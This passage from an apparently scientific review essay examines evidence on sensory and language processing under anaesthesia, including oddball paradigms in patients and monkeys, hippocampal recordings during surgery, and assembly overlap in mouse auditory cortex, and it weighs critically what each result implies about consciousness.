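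It is also unclear what the surviving local effect represents. The 2025 paper suggests adaptation, which continues in early auditory cortex under anaesthesia. *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding* (Strauss, 2015) supports a similar interpretation for sleep. The mismatch response remained in every sleep stage tested, but it lacked a peak that reflects prediction error in waking. If the same is true under anaesthesia, the surviving local effect in auditory cortex is not evidence that the brain is still predicting sounds.

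### Attention, memory and the missing global effect

The sedated patients who lost the global effect could still respond to commands. If they were conscious, losing the effect is not the same as losing consciousness. They might have lost it because they stopped attending to the sequences or could no longer remember which one was common.

Task performance strongly supports this objection. Under propofol sedation, two of the seven patients in the 2021 study pressed the button only at the wrong times. Under dexmedetomidine sedation, the global effect appeared only in the four patients who were still doing the task, with hit rates between 29% and 65%. The local effect appeared in both good and poor performers.

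The awake patients in the sleep study provide even better evidence, because they had received no sedative. Three of the five detected between 47% and 78% of the rare sequences, and all three had a global effect in the evoked potential. The other two detected 13% and 6% and had no global effect, although they were awake and presumably heard the vowels. Nourski and colleagues also cite experiments in which the global effect weakened when awake people attended to a visual task instead. They conclude that the effect measures attention and effort rather than consciousness, and they recommend simpler tests that do not depend on a task.

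A defender of global workspace theory can reply that a person may hear every vowel without noticing that a sequence has broken the rule. The theory concerns conscious access to particular information, so it predicts a global effect only in someone who notices. This defends the theory well, but it makes a missing global effect weak evidence about anaesthesia. The missing effect suggests only that the patient did not notice the broken rule. Even low doses impair memory, so a sedated patient could hear each vowel clearly and still lose track of the pattern.

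A global effect is more informative when it is present. It requires some record of a pattern that extends over many seconds, and Nourski's group did not find it convincingly in any unresponsive patient. One site in one patient under dexmedetomidine had a statistically significant effect in high-frequency power, but it had shown no response when the patient was awake or sedated, and the group treated it as a false positive. During sleep, the only two sites with a global effect in the evoked potential were in the patient who had brief arousals.

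### Stronger oddball responses in anaesthetised monkeys

*Propofol-mediated loss of consciousness disrupts predictive routing and local field phase modulation* (Xiong, Donoghue and colleagues, 2024) reports the test in two monkeys that listened without having to respond. A change in task performance so cannot explain the results, although the awake monkeys may have paid attention to the tones. The team recorded from a sensory area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and from the frontal eye fields and prefrontal cortex further forward.

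The experiment tested predictive routing, a version of predictive processing which proposes that slower rhythms (alpha and beta, roughly 8 to 30 Hz) carry predictions from frontal areas and suppress the response to familiar sounds, while gamma rhythms carry signals about surprising sounds forwards. Responses in the awake monkeys fitted this proposal. MIT News' *The way sensory prediction changes under anesthesia* reports that oddballs increased gamma activity and reduced alpha and beta activity in both the sensory area and the frontal eye fields.

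Under propofol, a local oddball raised gamma activity in the sensory area more than it had in waking. Neurons there also fired more after the oddball, although their overall firing had declined. Gamma power can increase without more spikes, as the recordings from human auditory cortex showed, so the increased firing is additional evidence that the area responded. Neurons in the frontal eye fields no longer fired more after the oddball. A computer program that had identified oddballs from frontal activity in the awake monkeys could not do so reliably under propofol, whether the oddball was local or global.

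Xiong and colleagues attribute the stronger gamma response to the loss of slower rhythms from frontal cortex that normally inhibit the sensory response. They conclude that conscious perception involves prefrontal as well as sensory activity. If the monkeys were unconscious, the results are good evidence that a large response to a surprising tone in sensory cortex is not enough for conscious perception. They are weaker evidence that prefrontal activity is necessary, because propofol changed many parts of the brain at once. The frontal loss is also not specific to surprising tones, since Tauber and colleagues found it with ordinary ones.

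Later work makes the predictive explanation less certain. Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues showed visual oddballs to mice and monkeys in *Adaptation not prediction drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*. Local oddballs produced strong spiking responses that spread forwards from one area to the next. Global oddballs produced weak responses that were absent from most visual areas and clearer in prefrontal cortex. If auditory cortex behaves the same way, the surviving response to a local oddball may depend mostly on adaptation, and propofol may enhance that response without removing any prediction from it.

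### Waking the monkeys without changing the drug

In all these comparisons, as in the click experiments, the dose and the subject's state change together. Tasserie and colleagues avoided this problem by stimulating the central thalamus, a group of nuclei between the brainstem's arousal systems and the cortex, while keeping the propofol dose constant. They implanted electrodes in two macaques and scored arousal from 0 to 11. Both monkeys scored 11 when awake and 0 under propofol. Weak stimulation raised the score to 3, and strong stimulation raised it to 9. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved their limbs. Stimulating a control site in the ventrolateral thalamus left the score at 0.

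The team then played local/global tone sequences while a brain scanner measured changes in blood oxygen. Compared with propofol alone, strong central stimulation enhanced the local effect in and around auditory cortex. It also partly restored the global effect, with stronger responses in prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex. Stimulation raised one monkey's heart rate and blood pressure, which can affect such scans. However, a steady shift would cancel out, because the global effect compares rare and common sequences under the same stimulation.

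Tasserie's group found no region where either effect differed significantly between the stimulated monkeys and awake ones. This is a weak test of full recovery, because the waking data came from three other monkeys in an earlier experiment, and groups this small could easily fail to show a real difference. As *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out, the team also did not run the local/global test while stimulating the control site. Strong stimulation there might have enhanced the global effect without waking the monkeys, which would count against the effect as a marker of consciousness.

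Other experiments confirm that thalamic stimulation can reverse anaesthesia. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) describe using it to wake two macaques during a steady propofol infusion and reverse the cortical changes that had accompanied unconsciousness. Neuroscience News' *Researchers stimulate areas vital to consciousness in monkeys' brains* describes similar work in which stimulating the central lateral thalamus at 50 Hz woke monkeys and made their responses to auditory oddballs resemble those of awake monkeys. These monkeys became unconscious again as soon as the stimulation stopped.

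These results support a view much like the one French, Verzeano and Magoun proposed in 1953, that a cortical response contributes to experience only when systems below the cortex keep the cortex aroused. This view is also consistent with the responses of the volunteers whom physostigmine woke from propofol.

The central thalamus is probably not the only route for this arousal. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that were awake and moving one to three days after surgeons removed almost all of the thalamus. In people, damage confined to the thalamus did not abolish wakefulness. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* cites experiments in which researchers woke rats from sevoflurane anaesthesia by applying carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, to the prefrontal cortex. Redinbaugh,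 Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, note that thalamic stimulation can increase or decrease consciousness, depending on the target and the settings.

The arousal view also leaves open whether cortical activity can be sufficient for consciousness. Arousal might be a separate requirement, so the same cortical activity would produce experience in an aroused brain but not in an anaesthetised one. Or arousal might matter only because it changes cortical activity, and the activity of a fully aroused cortex could still be sufficient. Thalamic stimulation both woke the monkeys and changed their cortical activity, so its effects are consistent with either possibility.

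## Stories played to the anaesthetised hippocampus

To follow speech, a listener has to identify words, retrieve their meanings and combine them, and experimenters can test these steps separately. In *Dissociating speech perception and comprehension at reduced levels of awareness*, Davis and colleagues (2007) used functional MRI to scan volunteers as they listened to sentences while awake and at two levels of propofol sedation. Some sentences contained words with more than one meaning, such as "bark", which take extra work to understand. At every level, speech activated the temporal lobes more than matched noise did, even when only a loud command could rouse the volunteers. But the additional frontal and temporal response to ambiguous sentences disappeared under light sedation, when people could still answer questions, though slowly. The brain apparently still registers speech at doses that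 stop it from working out what a sentence means.

Kallionpää, Scheinin and colleagues (2018) at the University of Turku reached a similar result with EEG in *Spoken words are processed during dexmedetomidine-induced unresponsiveness*. They gave 47 healthy volunteers dexmedetomidine or propofol until they stopped responding, then played them sentences that ended in either an expected word or an odd one. In awake people, an odd ending evokes a larger N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 ms after the word. This difference disappeared under both drugs. Words still evoked an N400 under dexmedetomidine, so some processing of single words probably continued. The volunteers later recognised none of the sentences. However, the university reported that some unpleasant sounds played during the same sessions left a trace, because the volunteers afterwards reacted faster to them than to new sounds.

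Both experiments suggest that anaesthetised people can process words to some extent but not sentences. Neither could record individual neurons. Katlowitz, Cole and colleagues (2026) did, and reported in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* that neurons carried information about the meaning, grammar and context of words in a podcast.

### Recording from tissue about to be removed

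The hippocampus is a curved structure on the inner side of the temporal lobe, and people need it to form new memories of events. It is an evolutionarily older kind of cortex, with fewer layers than the six-layered neocortex, which includes all the sensory and association areas described so far.

The team studied seven people who were having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. The surgeon first removed the outer part of the lobe near its tip, which exposed the hippocampus, and then paused for up to 30 minutes. During the pause, the team inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon shank with 384 recording channels that can pick up more than a hundred neurons at once. They played sounds for about 15 minutes, using tones in three of the recordings and podcasts in four. The surgeon then removed the hippocampus as planned.

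All the patients were anaesthetised with propofol to a depth suitable for surgery. The anaesthetists aimed for a bispectral index of 45 to 60, lower than the median of 67 in the patients who heard clicks and words while losing responsiveness. The patients in the hippocampal study were therefore probably more deeply anaesthetised, although nobody tested whether they could respond during the recordings.

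*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies with the article. It has since published two corrections, one in mid-2026 and an *Author Correction* (2026) on 1 September. The figures in the reports and replies predate both corrections, so some may differ from those in the corrected article.

### Rare tones

The two tones, at 200 Hz and 5,000 Hz, each lasted 100 ms and played at random intervals of one to three seconds. One tone made up 80% of the series and the other 20%. Halfway through, the team swapped the rare and common tones, which let them separate a neuron's preference for a tone from its response to rarity. Two patients completed this version, and the team recorded 150 units from them. The third patient heard an earlier version without the swap, so the team used those data only to study responses to tones in general.

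The team measured how much information the neurons carried by testing a decoding program on trials it had not been trained on, as Tauber's group had done in monkeys. This program was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two sets of responses. The team used equal numbers of common and rare tones, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Which tone? | Common or rare? |
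|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Averaged voltage response | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Power at 70–150 Hz | 0.72 | 0.53 |

These are median accuracies from the review file. The program identified the tone fairly well but could barely distinguish rare tones from common ones. The first version of the manuscript gave accuracies of 0.52 to 0.56 for rare tones, and the revised text gives a range from chance to 0.53 for spikes. The result was statistically significant for the two patients combined but not for one of them alone.

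Each patient heard 60 rare tones, so a balanced test has about 120 trials, and guessing on all of them would give an accuracy with a standard error of √(0.25/120), or about 4.6 percentage points. A score of 53% in one patient is therefore weak evidence, since it is well within the range of guessing. Decoding from field potentials in individual frequency bands reached 62% for rare tones, but an early version of that analysis also included accuracies as low as 35%. That is 15 points below chance, while 62% is only 12 points above it, which suggests that these estimates are noisier than their small p-values imply.

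The responses of individual neurons are better evidence. When a referee asked for a stricter threshold, Katlowitz and colleagues reported that 9.3% of the 150 units, or about 14, responded differently to rare and common tones at p < 0.001. Only 0.15 units would be expected to pass by chance. So some hippocampal neurons probably did distinguish the tones, although the population as a whole carried little usable information about rarity on any single trial.

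Slow adaptation could explain this response without any expectation, because the common tone recurred about every 2.5 seconds on average and the rare one about every 10. Swapping the tones does not rule this out. One referee similarly objected that the design, unlike the local/global test, could not distinguish adaptation from the detection of a broken rule. The random timing may also have weakened the response, because earlier work in awake people suggests that the hippocampus responds most to oddballs that arrive at predictable moments.

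The same referee questioned whether neurons that distinguished the tones were responding to pitch. The team had not measured loudness at the patient's ear, and a speaker or a room can weaken one frequency more than another. The team replied that they had calibrated the speakers to within 5 decibels across the relevant range, but the two tones could still have differed by up to 10 decibels. They changed "tone frequency" to "tone identity" in the text and added that similar proportions of neurons responded to each tone. The objection concerns what the neurons were responding to more than whether sound reached them, since a neuron that responds to loudness is still receiving a signal from the ears.

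The referee was also surprised that about 70% of the hippocampal neurons responded to plain tones, because a study of rats had found 1.7% when the animals listened passively. With stricter thresholds, the share fell to 55% at p < 0.01 and 28.5% at p < 0.001, which is still far above chance. Katlowitz and colleagues suggested that people have more experience with sounds than rats do, and noted that they had not selected neurons in advance.

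### Did the hippocampus learn?

Over about ten minutes, rare tones became easier to decode, while tone identity became harder to decode. The team first interpreted this as learning and titled the submitted manuscript "Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus".

The referees suggested other causes: the depth of anaesthesia might have drifted, or the probe might have lost some neurons and gained others. One referee thought the change was too slow to be learning, because a listener can recognise the structure of such a simple series after the first rare tone. The referee added that adaptation alone might explain why the tones became harder to tell apart. If so, that decline might be unrelated to the small improvement for rare tones.

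The team had no record of the bispectral index during the sessions. They argued that the depth of anaesthesia was unlikely to change much in 15 minutes of stable surgery, and their software detected no sign that the recorded neurons had changed. They also pointed out that learning is usually gradual. But they agreed that the evidence for learning was only suggestive, and replaced "learning" in the title with "plasticity", which also covers adaptation. They changed "unconscious" to "anesthetized" after two other referees, Robert Knight and Eduardo Sandoval, objected that propofol is only one way of becoming unconscious.

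The team also built a simulated network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and trained it only to distinguish two tones. A decoder could still identify rare tones from the network's activity. Cutting the connections from the inhibitory neurons made rare tones much harder to decode. A circuit can therefore become sensitive to rare sounds without a separate mechanism for detecting them. But the model received each tone already categorised, on its own input channel. Katlowitz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore cannot show that the hippocampus itself performs this computation.

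### How to look for meaning in spikes

The podcast recordings came from two patients at first. When referees objected to the small sample, the team added two more, for a total of 375 units.

The main analysis represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers derived from how people use the word in large collections of text. Words with similar meanings have similar lists, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday". The team then fitted an equation for each neuron:

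predicted firing = b₀ + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are numbers that summarise the word's embedding, and the b's are weights specific to that neuron. The team estimated the weights from some of the words and used them to predict the neuron's firing for others. If the predictions correlate with the actual firing, the neuron's activity contains information related to the embedding. The predictions were better than chance in all four patients.

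A second analysis sorted words into categories of meaning, such as proper nouns, and into parts of speech, such as verbs and adjectives. Many neurons distinguished several categories, and 68.5% of units showed some coding of meaning at p < 0.001. A support vector machine could identify a word's category from the combined activity, again with chance at 0.5. With field potentials, its mean accuracy was 0.52 to 0.57 for meaning and 0.47 to 0.56 for part of speech, depending on the frequency band. The team describes its accuracy with spikes as about the same or somewhat better.

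One referee worried that these results might come from hidden regularities in speech. For example, if nouns tended to precede longer pauses than verbs do, a neuron that responded only to the pauses would seem to distinguish nouns from verbs.

Word length is a more specific concern, since articles and pronouns are short and names are often long. Suppose a neuron fires only two spikes, both at the start of every word. Its average rate is 10 spikes a second during a 200 ms word and 4 during a 500 ms word. Because common words tend to be short, this neuron would seem to fire more for common words, although it responds only to the start of a word. The team did find higher firing for more common words, with a mean correlation of 0.48.

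Katlowitz and colleagues focused on how common each word was because listeners can learn that only through years of exposure to a language. They included word length as a separate term in this analysis and reported that neurons in all four patients strongly encoded how common a word was. The correction helps, but a linear term for length cannot fully remove a relation like the one in the example, where the rate falls in proportion to 1/length.

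The field potentials add to this concern. The two best predictors of meaning were the slope of the power spectrum and the coupling between theta rhythms (4 to 8 cycles a second) and high gamma. The slope predicted the embeddings with a mean correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 for power in ordinary frequency bands. The coupling distinguished at least eight categories of meaning on 99.3% of channels. A theta cycle lasts 125 to 250 ms, so a short word contains only one or two, and estimates of coupling from such short recordings tend to be inflated. The team discarded spikes that came more than 50 ms after the end of a word. If they cut the field potentials in the same way, these measures would depend on word length even if the brain did not respond to speech.

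### Upcoming words

The team's most striking claim is that the neurons carried information about words the patient had not yet heard. They used the same kind of equation but replaced the current word's embedding with that of the next word or one up to several places ahead. The predictions were still better than chance.

The brain could produce this result without predicting anything, because each word in speech contains information about the next. If a neuron fires more to "the", and a noun usually follows "the", then the noun's embedding will help to predict how strongly the neuron fired just before it, even if the neuron responds only to the current word. In their reply, Katlowitz and colleagues cited a 2025 preprint by Schönmann and co-authors that makes this argument about recordings from awake listeners. They added a note that their results do not necessarily imply active prediction.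 The published abstract still lists "online prediction" among the functions that persist under anaesthesia.

The team also tested surprisal, the logarithmic measure of surprise they had used for the vowel sequences. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate each word's probability given the words before it. Neurons fired slightly more to surprising words. A rare word can be predictable in context. In the team's example, "bathwater" is rare but entirely expected after "throw out the baby with the". A neuron sensitive to surprisal would therefore have to reflect the context as well as the word.

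The correlation between firing and surprisal averaged 0.06 and was significant in 246 of the 375 units. A correlation of 0.06 explains only about 0.4% of the variation in firing (0.06² = 0.0036), but it can be significant because the patients heard so many words. With 3,000 independent words, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√3000, or 0.018, so 0.06 is more than three standard errors from zero. But neighbouring words are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

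A passage based on the first two patients gives a mean of 0.11, with 187 of 195 units significant. If the method did not change, only 59 of the 180 units in the two new patients were significant. That is still more than expected by chance, but the replication is much weaker than the combined figure suggests.

The Turku group tested something close to surprisal with odd sentence endings and found no difference under propofol. Both results may be correct. Scalp electrodes detect little hippocampal activity, and an effect that explains less than 1% of a neuron's firing might not produce a measurable wave anyway. But the hippocampal result is too small to overturn the earlier evidence that people under propofol cannot understand sentences.

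*Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, a press release from Baylor College of Medicine, concludes that language comprehension and prediction do not require consciousness. The recordings support a narrower claim, that hippocampal activity under propofol is statistically related to features of the words a patient hears, including some that depend on context.

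### Comparison with awake patients

Referees also asked whether the same analyses gave similar results in people who were awake. The team added recordings from ten patients who listened to the same podcasts while doctors monitored their seizures. Microwires in these patients' hippocampi recorded 356 units. Three of the ten had also taken part in the recordings under anaesthesia, and the team reports that the main findings held in those three.

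The results were similar in anaesthetised and awake patients. At the strict threshold of p < 0.001, surprisal affected 40% of units under anaesthesia and 43% in awake patients, while meaning affected 68.5% and 52%. An early draft reported that upcoming words were easier to decode under anaesthesia. One referee called this a red flag, because nobody would expect an unconscious brain to predict speech better than an awake one. When the team compared each position separately, they found no significant difference between the two groups for any of the next five words.

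The comparison is good evidence that propofol does not abolish whatever the analyses measure, but it cannot show how much the drug weakens it. The anaesthetised patients contributed about 94 units each and the awake patients about 36, and a Neuropixels probe samples neurons differently from a few wires. A larger share of responsive units under anaesthesia might therefore reflect better recordings. Three patients took part in both sessions, which removes differences between people, but the electrodes and the neurons still differed. No awake patients heard the tones, so the oddball results have no waking baseline.

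It also does not show what the neurons were responding to. Both groups heard the same podcasts, so the results would match just as well if the neurons in both groups responded to pauses and word lengths rather than meaning. Researchers could test this by playing anaesthetised patients a language they do not know, with similar rhythms and word lengths. Responses that depend on meaning should then disappear.

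The anaesthetised patients also differed from the awake ones in that, before the recordings, the surgeon had removed the front of the temporal lobe on that side, a region many researchers consider important for word meaning. If the hippocampal neurons were coding meaning, the information must have reached them by another route, perhaps from the remaining temporal cortex or the opposite hemisphere. This is possible, but the close match with awake patients would then be more surprising than if the neurons were following simpler features of the sound.

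Independent evidence suggests that the hippocampus has some access to meaning. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a review, describes an experiment in which epilepsy patients memorised lists of 12 words. Theta rhythms in the hippocampus were related to how close the words were in meaning. This makes the semantic interpretation of the podcast results plausible, but the patients in this experiment were awake and deliberately recalling words.

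### Sound beyond the auditory cortex

The recordings are strong evidence that sound evokes responses beyond the early sensory areas under anaesthesia. The hippocampus is many synapses from the ear, yet its neurons distinguished two tones in patients anaesthetised deeply enough for surgery. This conclusion does not depend on the disputed claims about language, because signals from the ears must have reached the neurons even if they responded only to loudness and the timing of words.

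It is less clear how this fits with earlier recordings. Krom and colleagues found that propofol greatly weakened responses in higher auditory cortex, and in 2025 Nourski's group found that no local effect survived at hippocampal sites under dexmedetomidine. But those studies mostly looked for responses at individual electrodes, while Katlowitz's team combined many neurons. A weak signal spread over many cells can carry information even when no single site shows an obvious response. For example, if a decoder can tell two tones apart with 51% accuracy from any one of 100 neurons, and the neurons' noise is independent, it can reach about 60% by combining all 100.

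Averaging across neurons can also hide hippocampal responses. In the tone recordings, about as many neurons fired less after a common tone as fired more, so average firing hardly changed. An electrode that measured only their combined activity might have missed the response.

The signal may also have bypassed most of the association cortex. In rodents, auditory signals can reach the hippocampus either through the temporal lobe or from the brainstem through the septum, a small region near the middle of the brain. A similar route through the septum in people could explain responses to tones, even if propofol had blocked the usual path through the neocortex. It would not explain responses to word meaning well, because the brain would first have to recognise the words. If the semantic results are right, some detailed information must still pass through the temporal neocortex under propofol.

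One referee proposed that pattern recognition in the hippocampus might continue regardless of consciousness, while activity in the higher auditory cortex depends more closely on it, and Katlowitz and colleagues adopted this as one possible interpretation. It is compatible with global workspace theory, under which information that reaches the hippocampus without becoming widely available would remain unconscious. Baylor College of Medicine similarly suggests that consciousness may depend on coordination between regions. The experiment cannot test that idea, because the probe recorded from only one region. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language*, a reprint of the release, lists the single recording region and the single anaesthetic among the study's limits.

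If the patients were unconscious, the recordings are evidence that hippocampal activity of this kind is not sufficient for experience. A similar result in association neocortex would be a stronger challenge to theories of consciousness. People who have lost both hippocampi have severe amnesia but remain conscious, so few theories make experience depend on the hippocampus.

The team's explanation also weakens the assumption that the patients were unconscious. They suggest that sensory processing survives propofol but that consolidation, the process that makes memories last, fails. One referee objected that the experiment didn't measure consolidation. If the suggestion is right, a patient could in principle have heard part of a podcast and then forgotten it. Researchers would need evidence from the time of the recording to rule that out, and these patients had no way to report what they heard.

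## Evoked and spontaneous activity in the mouse auditory cortex

Katlowitz's team could match the neurons' spikes to the words of the podcast because they knew when each word began. Other parts of the patient's brain did not have this information. Cortical neurons also fire in silence, so an area that receives their spikes can register a sound only if the spikes evoked by the sound differ from those that occur anyway. Brice Bathellier's group in Paris measured this difference in mice and found that it largely disappears under anaesthesia (Filipchuk, Schwenkgrub and colleagues, 2022, *Awake perception is associated with dedicated neuronal assemblies in the cerebral cortex*).

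### Measuring the overlap

The group used mice whose neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron fires. They used a microscope to follow an average of 728 neurons at once in layers 2 and 3 of the auditory cortex, over about a quarter of its surface. They recorded eleven awake mice during ten minutes of silence, then while playing 50 half-second sounds 12 times each in random order, and then during more silence. The sounds ranged from pure tones to complex natural sounds. The group repeated the session under light isoflurane anaesthesia in five or six of the mice (the paper gives both numbers), which let them compare 3,641 neurons across the two states.

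Even in silence, many neurons fired together in short bursts, about once every two seconds. The group defined the neuronal assembly for a burst or a sound as the set of neurons that fired at least once during it. You can write an assembly as a list with a 1 for every neuron in the set and a 0 for every other neuron. The correlation between two lists measures how similar the assemblies are.

A sound rarely recruits exactly the same neurons twice, so a low correlation between an evoked and a spontaneous assembly might reflect only this variability. To allow for it, the group sorted the spontaneous assemblies into clusters and found the cluster most similar to each sound's responses. They then compared the similarity between the two, S, with a measure of reproducibility:

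R = (A₁ + A₂)/2

Here A₁ is the average correlation between responses to the same sound, and A₂ is the average correlation between assemblies in the spontaneous cluster. If A₁ is 0.4 and A₂ is 0.5, R is 0.45. An S of 0.2 would mean the evoked and spontaneous patterns are distinct. An S of 0.45 would mean a response to the sound resembles spontaneous activity about as closely as it resembles another response to the same sound.

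In awake mice, S was clearly lower than R. Under isoflurane, S rose until it no longer differed significantly from R. The same happened under ketamine with medetomidine and under tiletamine with zolazepam. Ketamine and tiletamine are both NMDA blockers, so the effect is not limited to drugs like isoflurane. But medetomidine is closely related to dexmedetomidine, and zolazepam strengthens GABA-A receptors, so results from these mixtures don't isolate the effect of an NMDA blocker.

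### A response that looks like background activity

A toy cortex with six neurons shows why this matters. Each string of digits below is one assembly.

| State | In silence | After a tone | After a chirp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 110000 or 011000 | 000110 | 000011 |
| Anaesthetised | 111000 or 000111 | 111000 | 000111 |

In the awake cortex, the pattern 000110 occurs only after a tone, so a later area that receives it has good evidence of a tone. In the anaesthetised cortex, the pattern 111000 could follow a tone or occur in silence. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

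odds of a sound after the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | sound) / P(pattern | silence)

If the pattern is as likely in silence as during a sound, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so observing the pattern does not change the odds that a sound was played, even when the neurons have responded to one.

An experimenter could still find a clear evoked response in the anaesthetised toy cortex by averaging, which requires knowing when the stimulus came. The later area lacks that information. The experimenter could even distinguish the tone from the chirp, because each has its own pattern. The rest of the brain may therefore be unable to separate a response from background activity even when the evoked potential is normal or one sound can be decoded from another. On this interpretation, anaesthesia preserves the response but removes what distinguishes it from background activity.

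The real mice only partly fit this interpretation, because under anaesthesia their cortical responses also lost much of the information that distinguishes one sound from another. A program that identified sounds by comparing each response with those from other trials was right 41% of the time in awake mice but only 7% of the time under isoflurane; guessing would be right 2% of the time. About 43% of the neurons belonged to groups that kept their response profile, but the responses most specific to a few sounds tended to disappear.

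The overlap with spontaneous activity may also be incomplete. Muller, Filipchuk and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the isoflurane recordings by a different method in *The Geometry of Layer 2/3 Cortical Sound Processing in Slow Wave Sleep*. They confirmed that identification accuracy fell more than threefold and that evoked and spontaneous patterns overlapped much more than in awake mice. But the remaining difference between the patterns only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). With six recordings, their test's smallest possible p-value is 0.03, so it could easily miss a modest difference.

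Even if the same assemblies were active during sounds and in silence, a later area might still receive some evidence of a sound. Under isoflurane, bursts occurred about 0.51 times a second in silence, so roughly a quarter of half-second periods would contain the start of one. Filipchuk and colleagues detected a burst during 41% of sounds. If they counted only bursts that started during a sound, a burst was weak evidence of a sound, regardless of which neurons took part. The assemblies also leave out how many spikes each neuron fired within the half second and when it fired them, and either could help to distinguish a sound from silence.

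### Changes before the cortex

To find where the difference disappears, the group also imaged the ends of fibres running from the auditory thalamus to the cortex. In seven mice, evoked and spontaneous patterns in these fibres remained distinct under isoflurane, with R at least twice as large as S. The cortex therefore received different input during sounds and in silence but produced similar output.

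Local circuits could cause this. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes slices of cortex that alternate between up and down states despite being disconnected from the rest of the brain. Drugs that mimic acetylcholine and noradrenaline replace this rhythm with activity more like that of the waking brain. If anaesthesia makes the cortex alternate in the same way, different inputs might each trigger much the same up state.

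However, the input to the cortex was weaker under isoflurane. The share of thalamic endings that responded at least twice to some sound fell from 25% in awake mice to 5% under the drug. This might be enough to make the cortex return to its usual patterns, even if the drug's effect on the cortex itself were small.

Anaesthesia also changes responses before the signal reaches the thalamus. Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier (2024), in *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem*, recorded from the cochlear nucleus, the first relay after the ear, in four mice. Some neurons that hardly responded to sound in the awake animal responded strongly under isoflurane, and others did the reverse. Sounds were about as easy to decode under isoflurane as in the awake mice if the decoder was trained on responses under isoflurane, but a decoder trained on awake responses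 failed.

This finding suggests a second way an evoked response could become useless. Suppose a tone evokes 101010 under anaesthesia, a pattern that never occurs in silence. Although the pattern would distinguish the tone from silence, a later area that had learned to respond to 000110 might not react to it. The brainstem recordings do not show that this happens, and later areas might adjust. But the recordings make it harder to attribute the changes in cortex to the cortex alone. They are also a reason to be careful with the brainstem waves that surgical teams record. These waves barely change under anaesthesia, but a summed wave can stay the same while different neurons produce it.

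### Distinct responses during sleep

Filipchuk and colleagues suggested that distinct, sound-specific assemblies might be a signature of awake perception. Their laboratory has since found such assemblies in sleeping mice. Muller and colleagues trained seven mice to fall asleep under the microscope and played them 60 sounds, which woke them only 2% of the time. In non-REM sleep, the population's response to sound fell to about half its waking strength, but evoked and spontaneous patterns remained separate. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between responses to the same sound was 0.82 for waking and sleep, compared with 0.33 for waking and isoflurane.

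The sleep result removes one concern about the original experiment, which is that the difference between evoked and spontaneous patterns might have been a by-product of movement. Spontaneous activity in an awake mouse partly follows its arousal and facial movements, which anaesthesia suppresses. The difference remained in sleeping mice, which move very little.

But the sleep result also weakens the proposed link with perception. If the sleeping mice did not hear the sounds, then distinct assemblies in the auditory cortex are not sufficient for hearing, and a mouse can be disconnected from its surroundings without losing them. Muller and colleagues suggest that sleep blocks sounds beyond the auditory cortex, perhaps in frontal areas. They also found that the imaged neurons failed to respond to 17% of the strongest sounds during sleep, compared with 8% in waking. That difference is too small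 to explain why the mice slept through nearly all of them.

Merging of assemblies could still be one of several ways to lose awareness of sounds. The comparison by Filipchuk and colleagues, like those under propofol, cannot separate this change from the drug's other effects. A more direct test would change the assemblies without changing the mouse's general state. For example, researchers could make an awake mouse's response to a tone resemble its spontaneous activity and see whether the mouse stops reporting the tone.

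### Signals that fade in the dendrites

Another group of researchers has looked for the effect of anaesthesia inside single neurons. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons are the main output cells of the cortex. Each has a cell body deep in the cortex and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that rises to a tuft near the surface, in layer 1. Sensory input can arrive close to the cell body, while feedback from higher cortical areas, and from thalamic nuclei that work closely with them, arrives mostly at the tuft.

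Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, explain how the dendrite boosts a voltage that starts in the tuft, which would fade before it reached the cell body if the dendrite were a passive cable. Strong input to one fine branch opens NMDA receptors and produces a local spike. Several local spikes together can open calcium channels where the dendrite first divides, and the resulting calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst.

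Suzuki and Larkum (2020) tested whether this still works under anaesthesia. They made mouse neurons sensitive to light and shone light on the tufts alone to imitate feedback. The light came from a thin probe with a small prism at its tip. *Double-μPeriscope, a tool for multilayer optical recordings, optogenetic stimulations or both* describes this design, which can illuminate a single layer of cortex. They then recorded the voltage at different depths along the dendrites. In awake mice, the light quickly made the cell bodies fire. Under isoflurane, urethane, or ketamine with xylazine, the signal faded on the way down and caused few or no spikes.

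As a rough model, let a neuron's output be F + cB, where F is the sensory input near the cell body, B is the feedback to the tuft, and c is how strongly the tuft influences the cell body. If F is 10 spikes a second and B is 6, the output is 16 when c = 1 and 10 when c = 0. Immediately after a stimulus, before feedback arrives, B is zero and the output is 10 in both cases. Real neurons do not simply add their inputs, but the model shows how a drug that lowers c could spare the early response to a flash and remove a later signal that depends on feedback, such as the one that distinguished a figure from its background in awake monkeys.

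In this model, feedback fibres could keep firing under anaesthesia and producing synaptic currents in layer 1, so field potentials recorded there might include a feedback response that no longer affected the neuron's output. In the slices that Raz's group studied, isoflurane instead weakened the response to fibres from other cortical areas. Both effects could occur in the same animal.

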